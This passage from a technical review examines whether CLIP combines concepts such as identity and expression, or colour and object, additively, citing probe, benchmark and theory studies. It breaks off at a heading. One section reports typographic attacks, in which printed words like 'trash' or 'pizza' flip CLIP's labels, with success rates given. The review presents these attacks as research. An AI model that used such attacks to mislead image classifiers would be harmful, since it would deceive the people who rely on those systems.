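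That number is hard to interpret. A threshold of 0.01 lets through up to about 1% of units by chance, so a layer with no such units could have produced a count nearly as high. But some of the units must carry real information, because a classifier using them recognised the expressions of 67 new people 67.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% for human participants and 16.7% for guessing. The selection also leaves out units that clearly respond to both identity and expression, which are the most useful for studying how the two combine. With only one photograph per pairing, the analysis can't separate interaction from noise.

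Zhou and colleagues also mixed two emotions in a single face by morphing between photographs, for example from happy to angry. A classifier trained on the two original expressions labelled each step of the morph. The share of faces it labelled happy followed an S-shaped curve with a rapid switch in the middle, as it does when people label such faces. The units themselves could still respond additively. Even if every activation changed linearly from happy to angry, the classifier would switch labels at some point for each face, and if most faces switched near the middle, the overall curve would be S-shaped. Plotting the activations against the morph steps would show whether they change linearly.

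Alice O'Toole's group at the University of Texas at Dallas ran 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people through a face-recognition network with 512 units in its top layer (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*). On average, identity explained 69.1% of the variance in a unit's activation, gender 0.45% and viewpoint 0.20%. The identity figure is somewhat inflated because, with only about six pictures per person, sorting the pictures into random groups of the same sizes would explain about 16% of the variance.

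The layer as a whole represented gender and viewpoint well, even though each explained only a tiny share of the variance in individual units. A linear classifier using all 512 units identified gender correctly 91.1% of the time, and a regression estimated the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. Parde and colleagues found that identity, gender and viewpoint lay mostly along different directions, although all three affected every unit. So even if expression explained under 1% of the variance of every person neuron in CLIP, the neurons together could still represent it clearly.

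The same group then studied expression in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification* (Colón, Castillo and O'Toole, 2021), using photographs of actors making seven expressions, seen from five angles. They trained linear classifiers on all the actors but one and tested them on the one left out. The classifiers recognised happiness 76.8% of the time and fear, the hardest expression, 42.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. So part of an expression's effect on the network's output is the same from person to person, as an additive code requires. The errors could come from interactions or from fear looking like surprise. The dataset has two photographs of each actor for every expression and angle, so a new analysis could use the differences within each pair to separate interaction from noise.

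In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) trained one network to recognise people and another to recognise expressions, then tested each on both tasks with faces seen from a new angle.

| Training task | Accuracy for identity | Accuracy for expression |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 53.8% | 44.4% |
| Expression | 20.2% | 53.4% |
| Types of land in aerial images | 29.6% | 33.0% |
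| None (a classifier on the pixels) | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| Guessing | 1.4% | 14.3% |

Each face network learned something about the task it wasn't trained on. But the network trained on aerial images identified people better than the expression network did, so this kind of learning doesn't require training on faces. Schwartz and colleagues also found that the main directions for identity and expression overlapped less and less from layer to layer. They found the identity directions by averaging each person's activations over all expressions, and the expression directions by averaging each expression's activations over all people. This averaging removes any interaction between identity and expression, so the result shows that their separate contributions become closer to perpendicular, but not whether adding those contributions reproduces the response to a particular face.

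Tazi, Berger and Freiwald (2023), in *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks*, seem to disagree, reporting that networks trained on one task did poorly on the other. This is partly a difference in emphasis, because they compared each network with one trained for the task, and by that standard the networks in the table also do worse on their untrained task. They also trained a network on both tasks at once, which did at least as well as the single-task networks and relied on different parts of the face for each task in its later layers. *Dissociation and hierarchy of human visual pathways* (2022) likewise reports that its best network for the two tasks kept them partly separate. CLIP is probably more like these jointly trained networks, because captions mention both names and moods, but it is under much less pressure to recognise every face.

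### When a written word contradicts the picture

A photograph of a dog with the word "pizza" printed across it also mixes two concepts, and researchers have tested CLIP directly on such images. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read, suggested using writing to fool it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They printed a short text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a linear classifier on the features of RN50x4 switched to the intended category.

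| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Before they added any text, the classifier was right about 74.2% of the photographs. Their most successful attacks worked 97% of the time.

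The researchers found the attacks with "trash", "meow" and dollar signs by looking at the neurons. One neuron responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". Another responds to piggy banks and to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Because the researchers used the neurons to predict which words would work, the attacks' success is good evidence that such neurons affect CLIP's decisions. None of the three texts names its target category, so the attacks can't have worked by matching the spelling of a label.

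A word printed on a picture can change CLIP's label without suppressing its response to the object. For one photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top guess was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" printed on the photograph, pizza got 83.7% and Chihuahua 1.5%. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a large increase in the score for pizza would lower the probability for Chihuahua even if the score for Chihuahua stayed the same. Testing whether the neurons' responses to the dog and the word add up would require four pictures: the dog with the word, the dog alone, the word on a blank background, and the blank background. The interaction formula would then apply directly, although the letters would also hide part of the dog.

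Other examples suggest that the outcome depends on how strong each cue is. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "bee" on an apple, and CLIP identified it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence in the right answer, but a larger "mountain bike" changed the answer. On a crossword puzzle full of other letters, "meat loaf" had to be large to have any effect. This gradual change fits the idea that CLIP weighs the word against the object, but the paper gives only individual examples, without success rates.

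Goh and colleagues also tried a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word while ignoring what it says, such as "green" printed in red. People take longer and make more mistakes when the word and the ink disagree. The researchers had CLIP classify such pictures by colour, choosing among written labels. CLIP can't take longer on harder pictures, but it made a great many errors when the two disagreed. A neuron that responds to both a colour and its name makes this confusion likely, since its activation alone doesn't show whether it responded to the ink or the word.

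The *Dyslexify* probes showed that vision-transformer versions of CLIP also pick up misleading words, but didn't measure how often a word changes CLIP's answer. In 2026, researchers were still developing ways to suppress the parts of CLIP that respond to text.

### Adding the heat maps of two words

Another line of work keeps the image fixed and combines the words. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to draw a heat map of the image regions that most affect CLIP's score for a given text. Using 60 photographs and two-word phrases such as "young horse", they made one map for each word and one for the phrase, then tried three ways of combining the word maps to match the phrase map.

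| Combination | Adjective and noun | Verb and noun | Adjective and noun, adjective wrong | Verb and noun, verb wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Taking the larger value at each point | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Multiplying | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

The numbers are average cosine similarities with the phrase map. Adding did significantly better than taking the larger value, but the difference was small. Multiplying would be right if CLIP used only regions that fit both words, but multiplying did much worse. In a picture of several horses, the map for "young horse" still highlighted the adults, but it highlighted the foal more strongly than the map for "horse" did.

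The maps could also be highly similar regardless of how CLIP combines words. When the adjective or verb was wrong, as in "white horse" for a picture with no white horse, the phrase map was almost the same as the map for the noun alone. Adding a second map that barely changes the noun map would therefore still closely match the phrase map. CLIP's scores were less consistent than the maps. When the added word fitted the picture, its own score explained 61% of the variation in the phrase's score, compared with only 11% when it didn't fit.

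The maps also reflect the text encoder more than the image neurons. Zhao and colleagues calculate a map by weighting the features of each image patch, and the text affects only some of those weights. The image's features stay the same for "young", "horse" and "young horse". If the text encoder's embedding of "young horse" is roughly the sum of its embeddings of the two words, the maps will roughly add up too. The result therefore doesn't show how a neuron's activation changes when a second concept is added to the image.

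### Adding the embeddings of two images

In 2021, Goh and colleagues predicted that arithmetic on mixtures of words and pictures would probably work in CLIP. Bachard and Maugey (2024) tried it with pairs of pictures in *SMIC*, while looking for a way to compress image collections. They took the CLIP embeddings of a landscape and a picture of people, multiplied the second by a number between 0.25 and 2, and added it to the first. They rescaled the sum to the right length for Stable unCLIP, which generates images from CLIP embeddings, and used the model to turn it into a picture.

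The pictures showed people in the landscape, and the people became more prominent as the multiplier grew. At the highest values, parts of the landscape disappeared. Rescaling probably contributes to this, because when the total length is fixed, a larger component for the people leaves a smaller one for the landscape. Subtracting the embedding of a river also gradually removed the river from the scene.

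Bachard and Maugey call this a proof that CLIP's embeddings are linear in meaning, but their evidence is a set of example pictures. The generator has learned to produce realistic images, so it may turn even a vague sum into a sensible scene. They also report that some sums fail, which they attribute to the two concepts never appearing together in CLIP's training data. They couldn't check this because OpenAI has not released the data. If they are right, the sums work for people in landscapes partly because such photographs are common, and they are least reliable for new combinations, where an additive code would be most useful. A stricter test would be to photograph the same people in the same landscape and measure how far that photograph's embedding lies from the sum.

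## Whether CLIP records which attribute belongs to which object, 2022 to 2026

A sum of embeddings can describe people in a landscape, but a plain sum of concepts can't record which of two people is happy, as the example of Ana and Ben showed.

Suppose a photograph's embedding has four entries, for man, woman, happy and sad. Adding the vectors for a happy man, (1, 0, 1, 0), and a sad woman, (0, 1, 0, 1), gives (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding those for a sad man, (1, 0, 0, 1), and a happy woman, (0, 1, 1, 0), gives the same vector.

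A small interaction term would fix this, such as a fifth entry that is 0.1 for a happy man or a sad woman and −0.1 for a sad man or a happy woman. The two photographs would then have the embeddings (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2) and (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.2). Their cosine similarity would still be high, at 0.98, but the sign of the last entry would separate them.

CLIP needs more than this because it has to match photographs with captions. If the text encoder records the pairing in the sixth entry instead of the fifth, the captions become (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.2) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −0.2). Each photograph is then equally similar to both captions, even though both encoders record the pairing. When CLIP picks the wrong caption, an encoder may have lost the pairing, or the two encoders may have stored it in different directions.

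### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built *Winoground*, a test that nobody can pass by recognising words alone. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions and found a photograph for every caption. The captions in each pair use the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants".

A model gets the text score for a pair if it picks the right caption for each photograph, the image score if it picks the right photograph for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

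| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Best model on each measure | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the image and group scores, which can happen even if a model doesn't have the pairings backwards. If one photograph scores higher with both captions, perhaps because it is clearer, the model gets only one caption right and fails the pair. Thrush and colleagues found signs of this in photographs from the same series, where most models had a group score of zero.

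CLIP did as well as people on the text score for one group of 26 caption pairs, including "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Swapping the words changes their meanings, so a model can often find the right caption without working out how the words fit together.

Some Winoground pairs are hard for reasons unrelated to binding. One caption describes a zebra as something that "starts with Z and ends with A". *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) examined these difficulties. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. A low Winoground score is therefore weak evidence about binding.

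*Test-Time Matching* (2025) criticizes the scoring instead. Suppose the caption "a happy man and a sad woman" scores 0.30 with its own photograph and 0.28 with the other, while the swapped caption scores 0.26 with its own photograph and 0.27 with the other. A model with these scores fails all three measures, because the first caption scores higher than the second with both photographs, and both captions score higher with the first photograph. The paper's alternative measure, GroupMatch, compares the totals for each way of matching captions to photographs. It would count this example as a success, because the correct pairings total 0.56 and the wrong ones 0.55.

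The difference between the two totals is the interaction formula applied to CLIP's scores, so GroupMatch tests more directly whether the scores contain the pairing. It is also easier, since guessing succeeds half the time. It also requires knowing that each photograph belongs to exactly one of the captions, which someone searching a photo library wouldn't know. The best result on the usual group score before that paper was 58.75%, from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts.

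### Swapped captions on a larger scale

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a benchmark with enough examples to test attributes and relations separately. It is called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) and has more than 50,000 cases. To test attributes, a model is given part of a photograph and chooses between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door", so guessing is right half the time.

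CLIP chose correctly in 62% of the 28,748 attribute cases. It averaged 56% on spatial relations, such as "behind", and 61% on verb relations, such as "eating". Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs.

The researchers then asked why the problem had gone unnoticed in standard retrieval tests, where a model finds the right caption for an image among thousands. They repeated the tests with the words of every caption shuffled, and most models did almost as well as before. Cutting the images into pieces and shuffling the pieces also lowered scores only a little. A model can therefore do well at retrieval without using word order, and CLIP's training is a form of retrieval.

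To fix this, they added very similar images and captions with rearranged words to each training batch, so that the model couldn't solve the batch from the words alone. Koishigarina and colleagues later found that this raised CLIP's accuracy from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation tests but only from 63% to 71% on its attribute tests.

Many of the wrong captions in ARO are absurd, so a model could reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture. Winoground avoids this weakness. Training on rearranged captions might also teach a model to recognise odd sentences instead of checking them against the image. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) deals with this influence of language, and describes ARO results as usually better than chance but far from satisfying.

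SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses wrong captions that are fluent and make sense. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP scored 80% on it when the wrong caption replaced a word with a new one, but 62% when it only swapped words within the correct caption. One would expect this difference from a model that recognises concepts but often fails to record how they belong together.

### Coloured shapes and purple lemons

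Simple artificial scenes remove most of the other difficulties. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2022) tested CLIP on pictures of single objects, pairs of objects, and objects in spatial relations. CLIP could combine a colour with a shape when there was one object, but did much worse when it had to tell which attributes belonged to which of two objects. On CLEVR-bind, a test of this kind, *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracies of 22.2% and 20.2% for two CLIP models, where guessing would give 25%.

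Yamada, Tang and Yildirim (2023) found in *On the Bias of CLIP for Object-Attribute Recognition* that the errors can be systematic. They made 494 pictures, each pairing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side, and had CLIP complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. They used RN50x4, the model in which OpenAI's researchers studied the person and emotion neurons.

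CLIP almost always named an object's colour correctly when it was the only object in the picture. With two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and about 80% of the time it gave the colour of the other object. For example, it called a lemon "purple" when the lemon was beside an aubergine. Moving the objects or changing their relative sizes made almost no difference. Yamada and colleagues call this the concept association bias.

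Adding vectors can produce the same mistake. Suppose "lemon" and "yellow" point in one direction because they nearly always occur together, and "aubergine" and "purple" point in another. The picture of the lemon and the aubergine then has the vector (1, 1). The phrase "yellow lemon" points along (1, 0) and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the picture. The wrong phrase, "purple lemon", has a similarity of 1 because it contains a word from each direction and so points along (1, 1).

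The researchers tested this explanation by recolouring the food. If a lemon is red and an aubergine green, neither colour is typical of either object, so "red lemon" and "green lemon" should match the image equally well. CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. It could still name the colour of a single recoloured object 80% of the time, so it hadn't simply failed to detect unusual colours.

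The bias varies between models and tests. Kang and colleagues tested two vision-transformer versions of CLIP on pictures from the same collection. The models scored 71.3% and 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Evidence that each encoder keeps the pairing

All these tests compare an image with a caption, so they can't show where the pairing of attribute and object gets lost. Koishigarina and colleagues tested the two encoders separately in a study presented at ICLR 2026. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, and trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The cube's probe, for example, predicted the cube's colour from CLIP's embedding of the whole scene. They trained one set of probes on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings, and tested both sets on combinations held out from training.

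CLEVR shows coloured shapes, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE show animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's colour depends on whether it is on the left or the right, which could give the answer away, so the researchers made PUG:SPARE, where colour doesn't depend on position.

| Scenes | CLIP choosing between the right and swapped captions | Probe on images | Probe on captions | CLIP after a learned linear map |
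|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in the caption tests and about 12% for the probes (25% on PUG:SPAR, which has fewer colours). CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right caption over the swapped one was close to chance, but the probes identified the right colour almost every time.

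For comparison, the researchers trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these artificial bag-of-words embeddings scored 66% for images and 85% for text. A perfect bag of words would score about 50%, because it would encode which two colours were in the scene but not which one was the cube's. The artificial encoders must therefore have kept some information about which colour belonged to which object, especially in text, so the comparison understates the difference between CLIP and a true bag of words.

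The probes also worked on more crowded scenes, though their accuracy on image embeddings fell gradually from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Their accuracy on captions stayed above 80%.

In another experiment, a picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and a linear classifier had to detect whether there was also a single red sphere. Since red things and spheres were present either way, a list of features couldn't give the answer. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Using captions instead, CLIP stayed at chance. (Exact counts of features would also solve this task, because there would be one more red thing than there are cubes, but counting that precisely in a crowd seems harder than binding.)

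If both encoders record the pairing in different directions, a fixed rotation or stretching of one set of embeddings should bring them together. In the example with six entries, it would only have to move the captions' sixth entry to the fifth position. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced CLIP's usual score, *y* · *t* for an image embedding *y* and a caption embedding *t*, with

*y* · (*At*),

where *A* is a single matrix. They left both encoders unchanged and trained only *A*, starting from the matrix that changes nothing and including swapped captions as wrong answers. The last column of the table shows the result. The map has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 428 million in the whole model.

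The image probes and caption probes also used more similar directions after the map. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between their weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

The gains were uneven on ordinary photographs. A map trained on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, raised accuracy from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, but only from 63% to 69% on ARO's attributes. It also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. The evidence for a simple misalignment is therefore stronger for artificial scenes than for the natural photographs people use CLIP on.

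### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can recover the pairing from an embedding, but not that CLIP uses it. The caption tests indicate that CLIP's own score mostly doesn't depend on the pairing, since CLIP's accuracy was near 50% with the same embeddings that let the probes reach 95% or more.

A probe may also detect information that training did not add, because even a network with random weights passes on much of what distinguishes one scene from another. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) applied probes to untrained networks. The probes identified whole objects, meaning the right combination of attributes, 71% of the time from images and 60% from text, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP.

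CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object. In the same study, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average contribution of each individual concept, such as a colour or shape, from the embedding. Probes' accuracy at recognising the concepts in an image then fell from 94% to 5%, but they still identified the objects 85% of the time. So the embedding contains information specific to each combination of concepts, like the fifth entry in the example.

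CLIP seems to encode these combinations case by case. The researchers trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects' attributes, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but for images, a probe on those embeddings identified the right objects less than 20% of the time, regardless of network size or the amount of training data. If CLIP followed a simple rule for combining "red" with "cube", a network should have been able to learn it from other colours and shapes.

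This qualifies the earlier result because a linear map can align combinations like those it was trained on, but may not work for new ones if each encoder builds its combinations in its own irregular way. None of the probe experiments used facial expressions, so they don't establish that CLIP's embedding records which of two people is smiling.

### Why training need not align the pairing

In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) express the argument about training mathematically. They assume that a picture and its caption both arise from shared content, plus details specific to each. With unlimited training pairs, CLIP's loss is lowest when both encoders recover the shared content.

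They then prove that another text encoder can reach the same minimum while giving a caption the same embedding before and after two of its concepts are swapped. They prove similar results for replacing a concept and for adding one. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because both the good encoder and the defective one minimize the loss.

The theorem proves that such an encoder exists, but not that training produces it. CLIP's actual text encoder must represent swapped captions at least slightly differently, or the probes on captions would have failed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared CLIP's representations of captions before and after an edit and found only small changes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.943 when the colour changed and 0.992 when the relation was flipped. A small difference can be enough for a probe, as the example with a similarity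 of 0.98 shows.

A milder version of the theory fits these results better. Koishigarina and colleagues propose that each encoder may learn the pairing separately because it helps describe that encoder's own inputs, while the loss does little to make the two encoders store it in the same direction. This also explains why adding swapped captions during training helps, since the loss then penalises a mismatch.

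### Whether cosine similarity is the obstacle

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from CLIP's basic design, which compares a single image vector with a single text vector by cosine similarity. They try to prove that no space of this kind can represent both what is in a picture and which attribute belongs to which object. They make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation.

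Their proof begins with a picture of two objects. Its embedding should be similar to the embeddings of those objects and dissimilar to all others, and by their measure the best position is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1. Next, they treat an attribute as a small shift. If *i*(*x*) is the embedding of object *x* and *t*(*a*) is the embedding of the attribute's name, then

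*i*(*x* with *a*) = (1 − δ) *i*(*x*) + *p* *t*(*a*),

where δ is a small number and *p* is the size of the shift. For a red car and a black ball, adding the two objects gives

(1 − δ)(*i*(car) + *i*(ball)) + *p* *t*(red) + *q* *t*(black),

apart from the final scaling. A black car and a red ball give the same expression, so their embeddings are identical.

This follows from the assumptions, but they already exclude the interaction between colour and object that binding needs, because "red" shifts every object in the same direction. Kang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the shift doesn't change the conclusion, but adding a part that depends consistently on the combination of colour and object would. Their condition for binding requires only that the two swapped pictures have a cosine similarity below 1, and a small interaction can meet it without making either picture's contents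 hard to recognise. An exact sum may be the best position for recognising contents, but nearby positions also work.

Kang and colleagues expected that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings could not restore the missing properties, but Koishigarina and colleagues used a linear map to restore the pairing of attributes with objects in artificial scenes.

Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch. As in CLIP, each encoder produced one vector, and training compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The scenes had up to two objects, and in the main experiments both encoders received them as lists of symbols instead of pixels. They varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training, then tested the encoders on scenes containing only objects left out of training.

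With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed about half of them in training to bind the rest accurately. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough in most settings. In the largest setting, with 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share increased from 30% to 40%. The successful encoders combined concepts by something close to multiplication, so each pairing made its own contribution but all pairings followed the same rule. Kang and colleagues' additive formula leaves out this kind of interaction between concepts.

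Cosine similarity therefore doesn't rule out binding, at least for two objects with a few clearly defined attributes. The result doesn't show that training on photographs and captions from the internet would ever lead CLIP to the same solution. Uselis and colleagues know of no real-world dataset with the complete sets of combinations that their method requires.

### Repairs and results in 2026

Even if one vector per image can be enough in principle, keeping more may be easier. Kang and colleagues compared every word of a caption with every patch of the image and trained a small network to score the resulting grid of similarities. The best version of this method reached 39.9% on CLEVR-bind and 68.1% on ARO's attribute test, compared with 20.2% and 61.8% for the CLIP model it was built on.

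Matching words to image patches doesn't solve the problem alone, because a word's vector already contains information from the rest of the caption. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) found that in "A yellow cylinder and a red cube", the word "red" could match the patches showing the cylinder. Its method adjusts the word vectors, without further training, to pull each object towards its own attribute and away from the others.

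*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) described each object separately, as in "large red rubber sphere". These descriptions were nearly perfect for finding individual attributes. But when the researchers averaged the descriptions' vectors into one query, the right image appeared in the top ten results in 9.4% of searches, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP. CLIP's embedding of a full caption is thus more useful than an average of its objects, and the paper compares objects one by one instead of merging them.

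Fine-tuned versions of CLIP still have trouble binding attributes to objects. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compared several of them across ten test categories. The original CLIP scored 65.0% for recognising objects, 53.4% for recognising attributes and 39.3% for binding. ReadCLIP, the fine-tuned version that did best on binding, scored 72.0%, 58.4% and 46.7%.

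## Whether concept vectors add up, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI represented emotions as sums of neurons in CLIP, but most people and many emotions have no neuron of their own there. Since 2023, several groups have instead looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, that represent the parts of a mixed concept. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others, so a search for directions can find concepts whether or not they have their own neuron.

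Most of this work measures the embedding instead of individual neurons. If the neurons responded additively and the step from them to the embedding were linear, the embedding would be additive too. But the embedding can be additive even if the neurons aren't, because interactions in different neurons can cancel out in that step. An additive embedding therefore wouldn't show whether the Trump neuron's response to a smiling Trump is the sum of one part for Trump and one for the smile.

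### Decomposable embeddings

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, gave the definition that later studies build on. Take two concepts, such as person and emotion, and embed every combination of their values. The embeddings are decomposable if each one is a constant plus one vector per concept value:

*u*(person, emotion) = *u*₀ + *u*(person) + *u*(emotion).

This alone doesn't determine the vectors, since we could add any vector to every person's vector and subtract it from every emotion's vector without changing the sums. Trager and colleagues therefore require the people's vectors to sum to zero, and the emotions' vectors too. Ana's vector then describes how she differs from the average person on the list, so it changes if the list changes.

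Equivalently, going from sad to happy must shift the embedding by the same vector for everyone, so that every entry passes the interaction test.

Few sets of vectors meet this condition. With 100 people and 20 expressions, the 2,000 embeddings would have to fit into a space of at most 1 + 99 + 19 = 119 dimensions. Real embeddings never fit exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. Averaging gives the decomposable set with the smallest total squared error. The constant is the average of all the embeddings, and Ana's vector is the average of her embeddings minus the constant. This is the same calculation as the two-way analysis of variance for a neuron, repeated for every entry of the vector.

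Trager and colleagues applied this to captions and called the resulting parts "ideal words", because each serves as a word without being the embedding of any actual word. In the caption "a green house", the word "green" can suggest a greenhouse. The ideal word for "green" comes from averaging over captions about several objects, so it mostly represents the colour. When the researchers gave an image generator the sum of ideal words instead of the caption's own embedding, it produced houses that were green.

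### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder gives these average embeddings for Ana and Ben:

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (7, 5) | (5, 1) |
| Ben | (1, 5) | (3, 1) |

The mean of all four is (4, 3). Ana's average is (6, 3), so her vector is (2, 0), and Ben's is (−2, 0). The happy average is (4, 5), so the happiness vector is (0, 2) and the sadness vector is (0, −2).

| Combination | Sum of the parts | Actual embedding | Residual |
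|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Ana | (6, 5) | (7, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Sad Ana | (6, 1) | (5, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Happy Ben | (2, 5) | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Sad Ben | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |

The second entry adds up exactly, but the first doesn't because happiness raises it by 2 for Ana and lowers it by 2 for Ben. The squared distances from the mean are 13, 5, 13 and 5, which total 36. The squared residuals total 4, so the sums explain 1 − 4/36, or 89%, of the variance.

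That figure overstates the fit because the averages include the embedding they are used to predict. The stricter check again estimates happy Ana from the other three combinations: (5, 1) + (1, 5) − (3, 1) = (3, 5). This estimate is 4 away from her true position and closer to happy Ben. With more people and emotions, each embedding affects the averages less, so the two errors become more similar. But a high explained variance still doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a new combination.

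### Exact addition and conditional independence

Trager and colleagues also worked out what exact addition would mean for CLIP's judgements. Their theorem treats CLIP as a model of probability in which a caption with embedding *u* and an image with embedding *v* satisfy

log *p*(caption, image) = *u* · *v* + constant.

If the captions' embeddings are decomposable, the dot product is the sum of a term for the constant part, a term for the person and a term for the emotion. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the probability of "happy Ana" is the probability of Ana times the probability of happiness, which means the two concepts are conditionally independent given the image.

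For example, if CLIP gives a blurred photograph a 60% chance of showing Ana and a 70% chance of showing a happy person, it must give "happy Ana" 42%, "sad Ana" 18%, "happy Ben" 28% and "sad Ben" 12%.

The converse of the theorem also holds if the image embeddings span the whole space. Suppose person and emotion are independent given every image. Then the interaction between the four captions' embeddings has a dot product of zero with every image embedding. Only the zero vector has this property, so the caption embeddings must be exactly additive.

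The name and the emotion only have to be independent once the image is known, so Ana could be happy in nearly all her photographs even if other people smile less often. A clear portrait of one person settles both the name and the expression, so learning one hardly changes the probability of the other. But if the picture is ambiguous, and a stretched mouth would be a smile on Ana but a grimace on Ben, the likely emotion depends on who it is.

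A picture of two people completely violates the independence condition. If it shows happy Ana beside sad Ben, the captions "happy Ana" and "sad Ben" should each get half the probability. Independence would give each of the four pairings of name and emotion a quarter, with no way to tell who is happy and who is sad, which is the binding problem again.

CLIP can choose the right label without exact independence between person and emotion. Trager and colleagues proved that replacing the captions' embeddings with their additive approximations leaves CLIP's choice unchanged if an image's best-matching person is the same whichever emotion the caption mentions, and its best-matching emotion is the same whichever person the caption mentions. Correct labels are therefore weak evidence that the embeddings add exactly.

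### Ideal words in practice

If CLIP's vector for a caption can be built by adding vectors for its attribute and its object, CLIP needs far fewer vectors. MIT-States, a set of photographs of objects in different states, such as "rusty bucket", has 28,175 possible pairs of attribute and object, which can be represented with 360 of these vectors, called ideal words. Trager and colleagues tested this with CLIP ViT-L/14 on MIT-States and on UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs.

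| Vectors that CLIP compares with the image | MIT-States, whole pair correct | UT-Zappos, whole pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| One for each full caption | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Embeddings of the separate real words | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Ideal words are more accurate than real words on both datasets. On MIT-States, they are also more accurate than the full captions they approximate. If the approximation were exact, the two would have scored the same, so the sums must have dropped some interactions that made CLIP less accurate. Because an inexact approximation can raise accuracy, these scores don't measure how close the caption vectors are to sums.

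The study's closest test to faces used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CLIP classified hair as blond or dark, and the researchers compared its accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender. With ordinary prompts, average accuracy was 87.6%, but accuracy for the worst combination was only 72.8%. The researchers then made a vector for each hair colour by averaging captions that mentioned men with captions that mentioned women. Accuracy for the worst combination rose to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell slightly to 85.5%. Averaging the captions apparently removed an association with gender that the ordinary prompts carried.

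Adding embeddings from the text and image encoders also worked. To search for photographs of one particular shirt, the researchers embedded a caption about "a shirt", subtracted the average embedding of shirt photographs and added the average embedding of five photographs of the shirt they wanted. On a scale where 100 means the right photograph always comes first, this scored 37.0, compared with 17.6 for the caption alone and 28.4 for a method that trained a new word for each item. The same method might work for a person for whom the model has no neuron, but the researchers tested it only on clothes.

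### Predicting a combined concept from its parts

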